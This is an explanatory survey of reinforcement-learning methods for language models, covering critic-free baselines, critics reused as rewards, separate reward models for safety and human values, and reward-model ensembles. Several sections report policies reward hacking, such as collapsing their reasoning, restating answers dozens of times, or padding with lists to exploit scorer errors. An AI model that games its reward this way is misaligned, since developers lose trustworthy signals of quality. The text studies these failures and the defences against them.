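*SAPO* (2026), a method for training agents, lets both losses train the shared network. It reads its value predictions from the logits, the scores that the ordinary output layer gives to possible next tokens, so it needs no separate value head. It makes a prediction before and after each of the agent's responses, and gives every token in the response the same advantage. Both predictions come from the pass that computes the policy's log-probabilities, and each task needs only one attempt.

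The paper acknowledges that the two losses still interact through the shared weights. It hypothesizes that predicting large values forces large differences between logits, which disturbs the structure the model learned in pretraining, so it uses a separate numerical scale for the predictions. This may reduce the interference but, unlike blocking the gradient, can't remove it.

A small head can still need a lot of data to train. *How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a lightweight value head to divide credit among an agent's actions. It gets the head's training targets by returning to two intermediate points in an attempt and running four short continuations from each. This takes 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment as the method it builds on, and 1.25 times the wall-clock time. The head was useful, since removing the credit for individual actions lowered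 success rates by 1.9 to 3.5 points.

### POISE: reading a baseline from the policy

POISE replaces the critic with a linear regression, called a probe, on numbers that the policy computes in a pass its update already requires. For Qwen3-4B, the probe has 5,123 inputs: the average hidden state over the last 10 tokens of the prompt, the same average for the end of the reasoning, and three measures of how uncertain the policy was about its next tokens. Choi and colleagues update the probe at every training step, and its errors never change the policy's weights directly.

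Using a probe that reads a response to set the baseline for that same response biases the update. Suppose the probe can use the hidden states to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and it predicts 0.9 for a right answer and 0.1 for a wrong one. With rewards of 1 and 0, the advantages shrink to +0.1 and −0.1, so the policy learns least from the answers whose rewards the probe predicts most accurately.

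POISE therefore samples two independent responses to each prompt and uses each one to predict the other's baseline. For example, the first response might be right (reward 1) and the second wrong (reward 0). If the probe predicts 0.6 from the second response and 0.5 from the first, the first response's advantage is 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 and the second's is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. RLOO would give much noisier advantages of +1 and −1.

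The probe's training data is crossed in the same way, pairing the hidden states of one response with the reward of the other. The probe thus learns to predict how likely the policy is to solve the prompt, rather than whether a given response is correct.

In runs on math alone, POISE averaged 50.1% on seven sets of competition problems. Without the swap, when each response supplied its own baseline, the average fell to 40.7%. A version that used only the prompt for the baseline, and so needed just one response, averaged 47.5%.

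The table adds averages for POISE and PPO to those that Choi and colleagues reported for RLOO and DAPO. All four are percentages over the same 17 benchmarks.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 50.2 | 34.8 |
| RLOO | 2 | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| PPO with a full-size critic | 1 | 57.2 | 49.3 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

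The comparison between POISE and RLOO best isolates the probe's effect, because both methods sample two responses per prompt and differ only in the baseline. The probe added 1.7 points on Qwen and 1.6 on OLMo. POISE also beat DAPO by 1.4 points on Qwen and 2.0 on OLMo, but it differs from DAPO in more ways.

POISE's lead over PPO depends on one subject for each model. On Qwen, it comes from the two logic benchmarks, where POISE averaged 22.3% and PPO 13.5%. On the other 15 benchmarks, PPO was ahead by 0.2 points. On OLMo, the lead comes from the two science benchmarks, and the methods tied on the rest. PPO also used λ = 1, which was not the best setting in Venkatraman and colleagues' tests. These results support the claim that a probe can match a full-size critic with far fewer computing resources, but they don't show that it trains a better policy.

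Choi and colleagues also compared the probe's predictions with those of a separately trained critic. Across four policies, the largest of them GPT-OSS-120B, and five datasets, the probe's predictions correlated better with actual success rates in 18 of the 20 combinations. But the probe received a response as well as the prompt, while the critic received only the prompt. On math problems with Qwen3-4B, the critic's correlation was 0.68. The probe's was over 0.8 with all its inputs but 0.57 with the prompt's hidden states alone. Much of the probe's advantage therefore seems to come from the response.

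POISE makes one prediction per response, so every token in a response still gets the same advantage, as in RLOO. Choi and colleagues tested it only with rewards computed by programs, and it's an open question whether a probe can predict the noisier scores of a reward model or a judge.

### RFPO: a critic that also supplies the reward

Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO), the method in *Unlocking the Critic*, combines the critic with the reward model. When a critic trains with λ = 1, its target at every token is the final reward. If that reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the critic's prediction at the last token estimates the probability that the finished answer is right.

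RFPO freezes such a critic and runs it once over each response. The last prediction determines the reward, and the predictions at earlier tokens serve as baselines. If a response reaches the length limit before it has an answer, RFPO still computes a reward from the last prediction, which estimates whether the response would have succeeded.

The name is a little misleading, because the critic first has to learn from rewards. Li and colleagues trained it during 800 steps of ordinary PPO on math problems, in which a program checked about 0.56 million responses. They then calibrated it on 512 more. With $v$ as the critic's last prediction and $\ell$ as the response's length, the reward is

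$$\hat r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v - b(\ell) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The correction $b(\ell)$ removes the critic's tendency to give longer responses lower scores. Long responses are wrong more often, so Li and colleagues measured this tendency separately among right and wrong answers to avoid removing a real difference. They set the threshold τ at 0.5215, which makes the share of rewarded responses match the share of right ones. A response with a last prediction of 0.80 and a length correction of 0.02 scores 0.78, which is above τ, so it gets a reward of 1. At a token where the critic predicted 0.65, the advantage is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35.

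The calibrated reward agreed with the checking program on 93.4% of the 512 responses. The correction and the threshold were set on those same responses, so agreement on new ones may be lower. The reward also became more lenient as the policy changed. At the start of training, the share of responses that RFPO rewarded was 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points higher than the share that were correct, and after 300 steps it was 4.5 to 5.4 points higher. In a run that used the program's reward for a random half of the responses, the final gap was 1.3 points.

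After 300 steps, a 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks with RFPO and 41.8% with PPO. This is weak evidence that the two are equally good, because the policy already averaged 40.0% before either run began. The earlier PPO stage, which used 0.56 million checked responses, had raised it from 35.5%. With little left to gain, a policy that learned almost nothing would also have finished close to PPO.

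The savings are clearer. Each step took 421 seconds instead of 582, and peak memory fell by 9.4 GB per GPU. Nearly all the time saved came from skipping the critic's update, so a team could save about as much time by freezing the critic and keeping the program's rewards. Preparing the critic and the starting policy took about 939 GPU-hours, while a 300-step run with RFPO saves 107. A team that needed the preparation only for the critic would need nine such runs to save as many GPU-hours as the preparation took.

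The critic's forecasts are most useful when many responses are unfinished, as about half were with a limit of 4,096 tokens. At that limit, RFPO used 264 GPU-hours, 19% fewer than PPO's 327, and its accuracy averaged over the run was slightly higher, at 47.6% against 46.6%. PPO with a limit of 5,120 tokens averaged 48.3% but took 388 GPU-hours. Li and colleagues did only one run of each kind, so the differences in accuracy are less certain than the difference in GPU-hours.

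### When the policy trains against its critic

Freezing the critic prevents the two losses from interfering, but a shared network can still fail if one role needs more accuracy than the other. For example, errors in a critic's baselines only add noise at λ = 1, but the policy can learn to exploit those errors if the same predictions are used as the reward.

Li and colleagues used the critic's raw last prediction as the reward. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, the critic gave longer ones lower scores, with a correlation of −0.43. The policy therefore learned to shorten its reasoning. Within 100 steps, its responses shrank by 73% and its accuracy on held-out problems fell by 17 points. Over the same steps, the critic's average overestimate of the true success rate grew from 0.19 to 0.70.

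Correcting for length without a threshold failed in the opposite direction. With the full correction, the policy reached 29.2% on the AIME 2026 competition, above PPO's best of 25.0%, but then fell to 16.2%, below its starting point of 21.2%. Its responses grew by a third, and a typical response went from stating its answer about 2 times to 68 times. The threshold prevents this because a response gains nothing from scoring above it, but it also prevents the temporary gain in accuracy.

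The critic's forecasts are also less reliable early in a response. After 4,096 tokens, it ranked a successful attempt above a failed one at the same problem 84% of the time. After 1,024 tokens, it did so only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, because its early forecasts mostly reflect how hard the problem is. When Li and colleagues trained with a limit of 1,024 tokens, fewer than 1% of responses finished. The policy's success rate within the limit rose from 5.5% to 19.3%, but its accuracy with room to reason fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

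## Does each human value need its own reward model or classifier?

A reward model's single score has to reflect everything the labelers cared about, and some of those qualities conflict. A detailed answer to a question about making poison may be helpful to the person asking but dangerous to others, so a labeler would rate it differently for helpfulness than for safety. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) therefore trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety in *Llama 2*.

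### Llama 2's two reward models

On Meta's own test pairs, the safety model agreed with labelers about which response was safer 64.5% of the time, and the helpfulness model agreed 62.8% of the time. For which response was more helpful, the safety model agreed with labelers 56.2% of the time and the helpfulness model 63.2%. The helpfulness model judged safety nearly as well as the safety model, perhaps because its training data included some safety comparisons. These results are fairly weak evidence that safety needs its own network.

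Llama 2 used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as one that might draw an unsafe response, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. It never added the two together, so a high helpfulness score couldn't make up for a dangerous answer.

The second reward model adds fairly little memory because it is frozen. At 7 billion parameters, it raises PPO's total from 280 GB to 294 GB by the byte count.

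### Safe RLHF and the second critic

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked labelers to compare responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to mark each response as safe or unsafe. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons, and a cost model on the harmlessness comparisons and safety labels. An ordinary reward model has an arbitrary zero point, but the safety labels set the cost model's zero point so that a positive cost means a response is harmful.

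The policy then trains to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the average cost at or below zero:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le 0$$

In practice, training maximizes the average of $r - \lambda c$ while adjusting the weight λ. λ rises when the average cost is above zero, which makes harm count for more, and falls when the average cost is below zero.

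A blended score that subtracts cost from reward at a fixed weight can hide harm. At a weight of 0.5, a harmful response with a reward of 3 and a cost of +1 beats a harmless one with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, by 2.5 to 1.5. At a weight of 2, the harmful response loses by 1 to 3. The developers would have to guess a suitable weight in advance, and they couldn't tell from the blended score alone if they had guessed wrong, because a harmless response with a reward of 2 and a cost of −1 also scores 2.5 at a weight of 0.5.

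The changing weight is also why Safe RLHF uses a second critic. One critic predicts reward and the other predicts cost, and the update combines their advantages:

$$A = \frac{A_r - \lambda A_c}{1 + \lambda}$$

If a response has a reward advantage of 0.6 and a cost advantage of 0.8, the combined advantage is +0.13 when λ is 0.5 and −0.1 when λ is 1. A single critic trained on the blended score would have to relearn its predictions whenever λ changed.

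With networks of 7 billion parameters, the cost model and its critic raise PPO's total memory to 420 GB. Giving each of 19 values its own scorer and critic would take 2,800 GB, including the policy and the reference model. A single critic with several outputs could save most of this memory, as could replacing the critics with a separate GRPO-style group average for each score.

The share of responses that human evaluators judged harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.45% over three rounds of Safe RLHF. Dai and colleagues also tried a range of fixed weights, and none did as well on both goals. This supports adjusting the weight during training, but it doesn't show that the reward and the cost have to come from separate networks.

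The constraint also applies only to the average cost. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8 have an average cost of −0.1, so a policy can satisfy the constraint and still sometimes write something very harmful.

### One network with several outputs

A reward model's output layer is tiny compared with the rest of the network, so adding outputs costs almost nothing. Nineteen frozen scorers of 7 billion parameters each take 19 × 14 = 266 GB. A single scorer takes 14 GB, and 19 linear outputs at a width of 4,096 have 19 × 4,096 = 77,824 weights between them, or about 0.16 MB. The single scorer also needs one pass over each response instead of 19. (Nineteen LoRA adapters on a shared base would save most of the memory, but each would still need its own pass.)

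These outputs need a label for each quality. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset of about 37,000 responses that people rated from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The reward models built on its successor, HelpSteer2, have five outputs and learn to predict the ratings directly, a method called attribute regression. If a response has a correctness rating of 4 and the model predicts 3.2, the squared error is 0.64. The team can then choose a weight for each rating, including a negative one for verbosity to discourage padding.

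*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model with 19 outputs for qualities such as correctness, safety and code readability. A small gating network sets the weights on these outputs separately for each prompt, and the weights add up to 1. For a question about explosives, it might give safety a weight of 0.7 and helpfulness 0.3. A response that scored 0.2 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness would then get 0.41. If the weights were reversed for a cooking question, the same scores would give 0.69.

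ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary reward model of the same size. It was also trained on additional ratings and preference pairs, which may explain some of the improvement, rather than the outputs and the gate alone. The 19 outputs can't interfere with one another because the main network stays frozen while they train. But an output can only use distinctions that the network already represents. If the network doesn't separate humility from politeness, a new linear output for humility can't either.

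In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), Zhang, Liu and colleagues train one shared network to produce both an overall preference score and several attribute scores. They report that training on each kind of score improves the other, which suggests that different objectives can share weights without harming each other.

### Detecting 19 values in a sentence

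Schwartz's refined theory lists 19 basic values and arranges them in a circle. Neighboring values, such as the two kinds of benevolence, are compatible, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) compares several ways of detecting these values in 74,231 sentences from news articles and political manifestos. About half of the sentences express no value.

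The simplest design is a multi-label classifier, a single network with a separate yes-or-no output for each value. Yeste and Rosso used DeBERTa-base, a language model small enough to train on a GPU with 8 GB of memory. The model has a width of 768, so the 19 outputs have only 14,592 weights in total.

The table gives macro-F1 scores. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of assigned labels that are right) with recall (the share of true labels that the classifier finds). Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the 19 values, so a rare value counts as much as a common one.

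| Design | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| One classifier with 19 outputs, standard threshold of 0.5 | 0.282 |
| The same classifier, tuned threshold | 0.315 |
| A detector for any value, then a 19-output classifier | 0.302 |
| Three 19-output classifiers, averaged | 0.332 |
| Gemma 2 9B, prompted with 20 examples, plus a detector for any value | 0.238 |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned with adapters | 0.236 |

Tuning the threshold helped more than adding classifiers. A classifier rarely gives an uncommon value a probability above 0.5, so the standard threshold misses many true cases. Lowering it to about 0.3 raised the score by 0.033 without retraining. Averaging three classifiers added only 0.012 over the best single one and took about three times the computation.

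None of these designs used 19 separate classifiers, so the study doesn't directly compare one network per value with a shared one. But the scores give little reason to expect that separate networks would be worth the extra resources.

### Did the hierarchy help?

Adding a first stage that detects whether a sentence expresses any value lowered the score on the 19 values from 0.315 to 0.302. This stage might be expected to reduce false alarms, and the detector worked fairly well on its own, with an F1 of 0.73.

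The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the classifier that runs after the detector was trained only on sentences that express a value, while the direct classifier was trained on all sentences. A direct classifier with the same extra word-list features as the gated classifier scored 0.316, so those features don't explain the gap. The presence detector also used another classifier's value predictions for the two preceding sentences, so the full pipeline needed three networks and still did worse than a single direct classifier.

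*Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) tests a different first stage, a detector for eight broad groups of values, such as conservation and openness to change. A specific value is allowed only if the detector finds its group. This can remove false alarms, but it can't recover a value that the second stage misses. If the value classifier finds 50% of the true cases and the group detector lets through 80% of those, recall falls to 40%. Another filter that lets through 80% of the remaining true cases would cut recall to 32%.

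In seven of the eight groups, the best direct classifier scored 0.004 to 0.018 higher than the best filtered version, and the difference was statistically significant in four of those seven. In the eighth group, self-transcendence, which covers care for others and for nature, the filtered version scored 0.307 and the direct classifier 0.302. Each configuration had only one training run, so the smallest differences mean little.

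The filters looked much better when Yeste and Rosso scored only the sentences that passed them. With a presence detector in front, the validation score for one pair of groups rose from 0.58 to 0.77, but the score on the full test set stayed at 0.58. Scoring only the sentences that pass leaves out the true cases that the filter rejected, so a team that tests each stage separately could easily think that the hierarchy helps.

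### Using a general model as the classifier

A prompted language model needs no training data, and a team can add a value by writing a definition, but so far this approach has been less accurate than training a classifier. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) gave the 19 definitions to Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 0.243, while a small DeBERTa classifier scored 0.293. The classifier had trained on about 45,000 labeled sentences from the same source as the test sentences, so the gap is stronger evidence that those labels help than that the larger model understands values poorly.

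*More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) tested prompted models with 12 to 123 billion parameters and found that larger models didn't always score better. Adding short explanations of the relevant values helped both the prompted models and trained classifiers. Including the whole document raised the trained classifiers' scores by 0.025 to 0.038 but didn't consistently help the prompted models.

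### From detecting values to aligning a model

A value classifier can also guide alignment without supplying a reward. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) adapted the advice of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to each person's priorities among 19 values, which they measured with a 57-item questionnaire. For each request, one prompted model rates the relevance of all 19 values as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies each rating by the person's priority for that value, measured relative to their average, and selects the two values with the highest products.

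Suppose someone asks whether to accept a promotion in another city. The classifier rates achievement and caring as 1 and tradition as 0.5, and the person's priorities are +1.2, +0.4 and −0.8. Multiplying each rating by its priority gives 1.2, 0.4 and −0.4, so the prompt tells the model to emphasize achievement and caring and to give tradition less importance.

The most successful version also uses LoRA adapters. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained one for each value, using DPO on pairs in which one response strongly expresses the value and the other doesn't. All 19 adapters share one base model, and the system applies only those for the selected values. Detection therefore takes one model for all the values, while steering uses a small adapter for each.

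A separate model rated the values in each response. The table shows the rank correlation between these ratings and the person's priorities, and an AI judge's score for logical quality.

| Personalization | Match with the person's values | Logical quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity in the prompt | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| All 19 priorities in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
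| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Adapters for the selected values | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Adapters and selected values in the prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Naming the selected values in the prompt worked about as well as using the trained adapters, so the adapters are worth training mainly to combine with the prompt. Human readers rated the logical quality of the combined version at 3.88, higher than the AI judge did.

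The evidence on value expression is weaker. Human readers rated value expression only for the version with selected values in the prompt. They rated the targeted values 0.19 points higher than in unpersonalized responses, a small difference on a six-point scale. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.48 with the automatic ones. The 0.522 for the combined version comes from automatic ratings alone.

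Some values may not need a trained component. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how a model responds on each of ten value dimensions, then using prompts where they are enough and updating weights only for the dimensions that prompts can't shift.

### Mentioning a value is different from upholding it

The detectors in Yeste and Rosso's studies would make poor reward models even if they were more accurate. The original dataset records whether a sentence presents a value as attained or constrained, but the studies merge the two labels. A sentence about a law that protects a minority and one about a law that persecutes a minority could both count as expressing concern for others. A policy trained on such a score would earn reward for bringing up a value, whether or not its advice respected that value.

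Keeping the two labels separate would take 38 outputs instead of 19, which would still add a negligible number of weights, but each label would be rarer. A detector trained on news and manifestos may not work well on a chatbot's responses, so it would need new labels before use as a reward.

### Rare values

In Yeste and Rosso's single-sentence study, the classifier practically failed to detect humility (F1 of 0.021), which appears in only 107 of the 44,758 training sentences. The average F1 was 0.238 for the eight values that appear in under 2% of sentences and 0.402 for the six that appear in over 4%.

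A separate network for humility would learn from the same 107 examples, but without whatever a shared network learns about value-laden language from the other 23,000 or so sentences that express a value. More labels would probably help more than another network.

Some values are hard to classify for reasons other than rarity. Protecting nature appears in only 2.0% of test sentences but had the highest F1 of any value, at 0.578, probably because words such as "climate" and "conservation" make it easy to identify. Freedom of action is more common, at 3.5%, but scored only 0.218. People express it in many ways and often only imply it, so more examples might help less than they would for humility.

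An average over all values can hide these failures, so a team that cares about humility has to check the humility score, whichever design it uses.

### Conflicting and overlapping values

A multi-label classifier usually predicts each value separately, so it can assign two opposed values to the same sentence on weak evidence. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, Yeste and Rosso add a step that evaluates the labels together, giving a small bonus to pairs of neighboring values and subtracting 0.2 for each pair from opposite sides of the circle.

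Suppose the classifier's evidence exceeds the threshold by 0.5 for power and by 0.1 for concern for others. Keeping both labels gives 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.4 after the penalty for opposed labels, which is less than the 0.5 for power alone, so the step drops concern for others. If the evidence for concern had exceeded its threshold by 0.3, both labels would have stayed. People do write about conflicts between values, and a strict ban on opposed labels would miss them.

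The step needs no extra network and made the labels fit Schwartz's circle better. A random ordering of the values had almost no such effect, so the theory adds some information. But the step changed the labels of only about 2.5% of sentences and raised macro-F1 only from 0.293 to 0.294.

Adding up the scores of overlapping values causes a different problem. In HelpSteer2, people's ratings for helpfulness and correctness have a correlation above 0.9, so giving all five attributes equal weight would count nearly the same quality twice. Schwartz's theory groups seven values under conservation and only four under openness to change, so weighting each value equally would give conservation almost twice as much influence on the total. Separate scorers wouldn't fix this, because the double counting happens when the scores are added.

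Conflicts between values also affect steering. Poole and Jahanbakhsh limited their system to two values at a time because using more tended to weaken each value's effect and risked making responses less coherent. They warn that adding together the adapters for two conflicting values may partly cancel their effects. The system was also worse at matching people who put power or achievement first than people who put care for others first, perhaps because ordinary alignment training had already pushed the model towards caring responses.

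### Combining the scores

Reinforcement learning usually needs one number per response, however many networks produce the scores. The simplest option is a weighted average, which lets a high score on one value make up for a very low score on another. A response that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on three values averages 0.63 with equal weights, so it beats one that scores 0.6 on all three. If the 0.1 is for honesty, that may be the wrong choice. Taking the lowest score, or setting a minimum for each value as Llama 2 did for safety, avoids this. But these methods also increase the influence of the least reliable scorer, and a humility detector with an F1 of 0.021 shouldn't be able to reject a response on its own.

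The scores also need comparable scales. If helpfulness scores vary by several points between responses and fairness scores by only a tenth of a point, the policy will learn almost entirely from helpfulness when the two are weighted equally. A common remedy is to divide each score by its standard deviation.

GRPO's own normalization doesn't solve this because it happens after the rewards are added together. For example, a group might have two responses that can each earn two rewards of 1. If the better response earns one reward and the other earns none, their advantages are +1 and −1. The advantages are the same if the better response earns both rewards and the other still earns none.

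*GDPO* (2026) normalizes each reward within the group before adding them. In the example, the advantages become +1 and −1 when the responses differ on one value, and +2 and −2 when they differ on both. The method then rescales the totals across the batch, which keeps the difference between the two cases. This takes a few lines of arithmetic and no extra network, but the scorer must give a separate score for each value.

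## Do several reward models prevent reward hacking, and can one do the same work?

Llama 2's two reward models score different qualities. A team can also train several reward models, called an ensemble, to score the same quality, so that a mistake by one has less influence on the policy. An ensemble adds networks to the pipeline, and its main purpose is to limit reward hacking.

### How training finds a reward model's errors

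Suppose a reward model overrates responses that begin by praising the question, and at first one response in 200 does this. Those responses receive positive advantages, so each update makes them more common. An error that hardly mattered on the original data can eventually affect most of the policy's responses.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this process in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preference labels for pairs of responses. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small model, without a KL penalty. True quality rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing.

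With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, this curve fitted the true score well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

If $a$ is 0.6 and $b$ is 0.2 (invented values), the true score peaks at 1.48 when the KL divergence is about 55 and falls back to zero at about 403. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and nearly the same $a$. Reducing $b$ to 0.15 in this example doubles the peak to about 3.0.

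More preference data also helped, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for it. Dropping the reward model doesn't avoid overoptimization, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods.

Random error explains only part of the pattern. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then a response that scores 2 points above average is, on average, 1 point better than average. True quality would rise more slowly than the score, but it would never fall. The fall suggests that the policy also produces kinds of responses that the reward model scores systematically wrong.

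A KL penalty worked like early stopping in these runs. It didn't raise the policy's true score at a given distance from its starting point, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

### Mean, minimum and disagreement

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of turning an ensemble's scores into one reward. The first takes the mean, the second takes the minimum, and the third subtracts a multiple $c$ of the variance from the mean, so that disagreement lowers the reward.

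Suppose three reward models score two responses, and response A cites an impressive source that doesn't exist.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Mean − 1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Response B | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

A has the higher mean because its two high scores outweigh its low one, but B has the higher minimum. The variance rule scores A slightly higher when $c$ is 0.5 and B clearly higher when $c$ is 1. B is the better response here, but if model 3 had scored A too low, the minimum and the variance rule with $c = 1$ would have rejected the better response.

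Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one expression, in which β is the coefficient of the KL penalty:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

The average is over the ensemble's scores. A very large β gives the mean, and a very small one gives the minimum. Keeping the first two terms of the expression's expansion gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. At a β of 1, the full expression gives 2.0 for A and 1.9 for B, the same as the variance rule with $c$ at 0.5. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, it gives 1.02 and 1.52, which are nearly the minimum scores. Under this formula, a weaker KL penalty therefore requires more caution about the scores.

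The minimum and the variance also require the models' scores to share a zero point. Adding 3 to both of model 3's scores doesn't change which response it scores higher, but the minimum becomes 4.0 for A and 2.0 for B, which reverses the choice. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a small term to the reward model's loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair towards zero.

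### Tests with simulated labels

Coste and colleagues used a setup like Gao and colleagues', with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models that differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training data. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between labelers.

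One test used best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged and has the reward model pick one of its $n$ responses. With 44-million-parameter reward models and up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles improved the final true score over the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. True quality never declined under the minimum or the variance rule, but it did under the mean when labels were noisy.

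Reward hacking was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with hardly any loss of quality, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which considerably limited how much the policy improved. Ensembles of four reward models generally did about as well as ensembles of five.

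Using five reward models is practical if they are no larger than the policy. At 7 billion parameters, the four extra frozen networks raise PPO's memory from 280 GB to 336 GB and its computation from 10 to 14 forward passes per response. The team also has to train five reward models instead of one.

### Errors that every member shares

Averaging cancels errors only if the members make different ones. If each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error of $K$ models is

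$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

At a correlation of 0.2, five models reduce the variance to 36% of a single model's. At 0.6, they reduce it only to 68%, and no number of models can bring it below 60%. (AsyPPO's paired critics had the same problem until they trained on different responses.)

Eisenstein and colleagues tested where useful differences between reward models come from. They pretrained T5 language models five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The resulting 25 reward models for each size and task had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs.

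The models disagreed much more about the responses that optimization selects. When two 3-billion-parameter models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% if they didn't. A few thousand steps of fine-tuning on preference data leave many of the features learned in pretraining in place, so two models from the same pretraining run tend to misjudge an unfamiliar response in the same way. A different pretraining seed changes the initial weights and the sample of text the network learns from, so the features differ.

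The table shows how often, in percent, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above one from the starting policy. The ensembles used the mean.

| Size of each reward model | One model | Five, same pretraining | Five, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |

Ensembles helped at every size, and using models with different pretraining roughly doubled the gain or more. But one 3-billion-parameter model did as well as five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining (3.9 billion parameters in total), and better than five with the same pretraining. The result was less clear on dialogue, where the single large model scored 77.9%, while the five smaller ones scored 79.2% with different pretraining and 77.6% with the same pretraining. A team that can get a larger pretrained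 model should probably try it before building an ensemble. It can also combine the two approaches, and Coste and colleagues found that ensembles still helped as the reward models grew.

In these tests the choice of rule mattered little. With the 3-billion-parameter models and different pretraining, the mean won 90.0% of comparisons and the minimum 88.3%. With simulated labels, however, the mean was the weakest rule under noise. Random label flips may produce more of the isolated errors that a cautious rule can catch, while human preferences can lead every member to the same mistake.

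Reinforcement learning still led to reward hacking. With the smallest reward models, even the ensemble with different pretraining produced worse summaries when the KL penalty fell from 0.03 to 0.01. The larger model's score dropped from −0.34 to −0.82 with the ensemble, and much further, from −0.46 to −1.78, with the single model.

All the reward models in the ensemble shared some errors. About 8% of the responses in the dialogue data contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses did. Summaries doubled in length, while policies trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries that left out numbers. All the reward models rewarded these changes, so disagreement between them didn't reveal the errors. Ensembles are best at flagging responses near the boundary between good and bad, but they underestimate their uncertainty about text very different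 from their training data.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites an earlier result that fits this explanation. In 2022, Gleave and Irving found that how much an ensemble's members disagreed was only weakly related to the ensemble's errors, and attributed this partly to the members sharing a base model.

### WARM: averaging the weights

Weight Averaged Reward Models (WARM) combines several reward models into one network (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024). The method fine-tunes several copies of a pretrained model on the same preferences, with different data orders, learning rates and starting checkpoints, then averages each weight across the copies. Developers still have to fine-tune every copy, but the finished reward model needs only as much memory and computation as a single model.

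Averaging the copies' weights works because the copies share their pretraining. Fine-tuning moves them only a short distance apart, and networks with weights between theirs remain accurate. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce a network that doesn't work.

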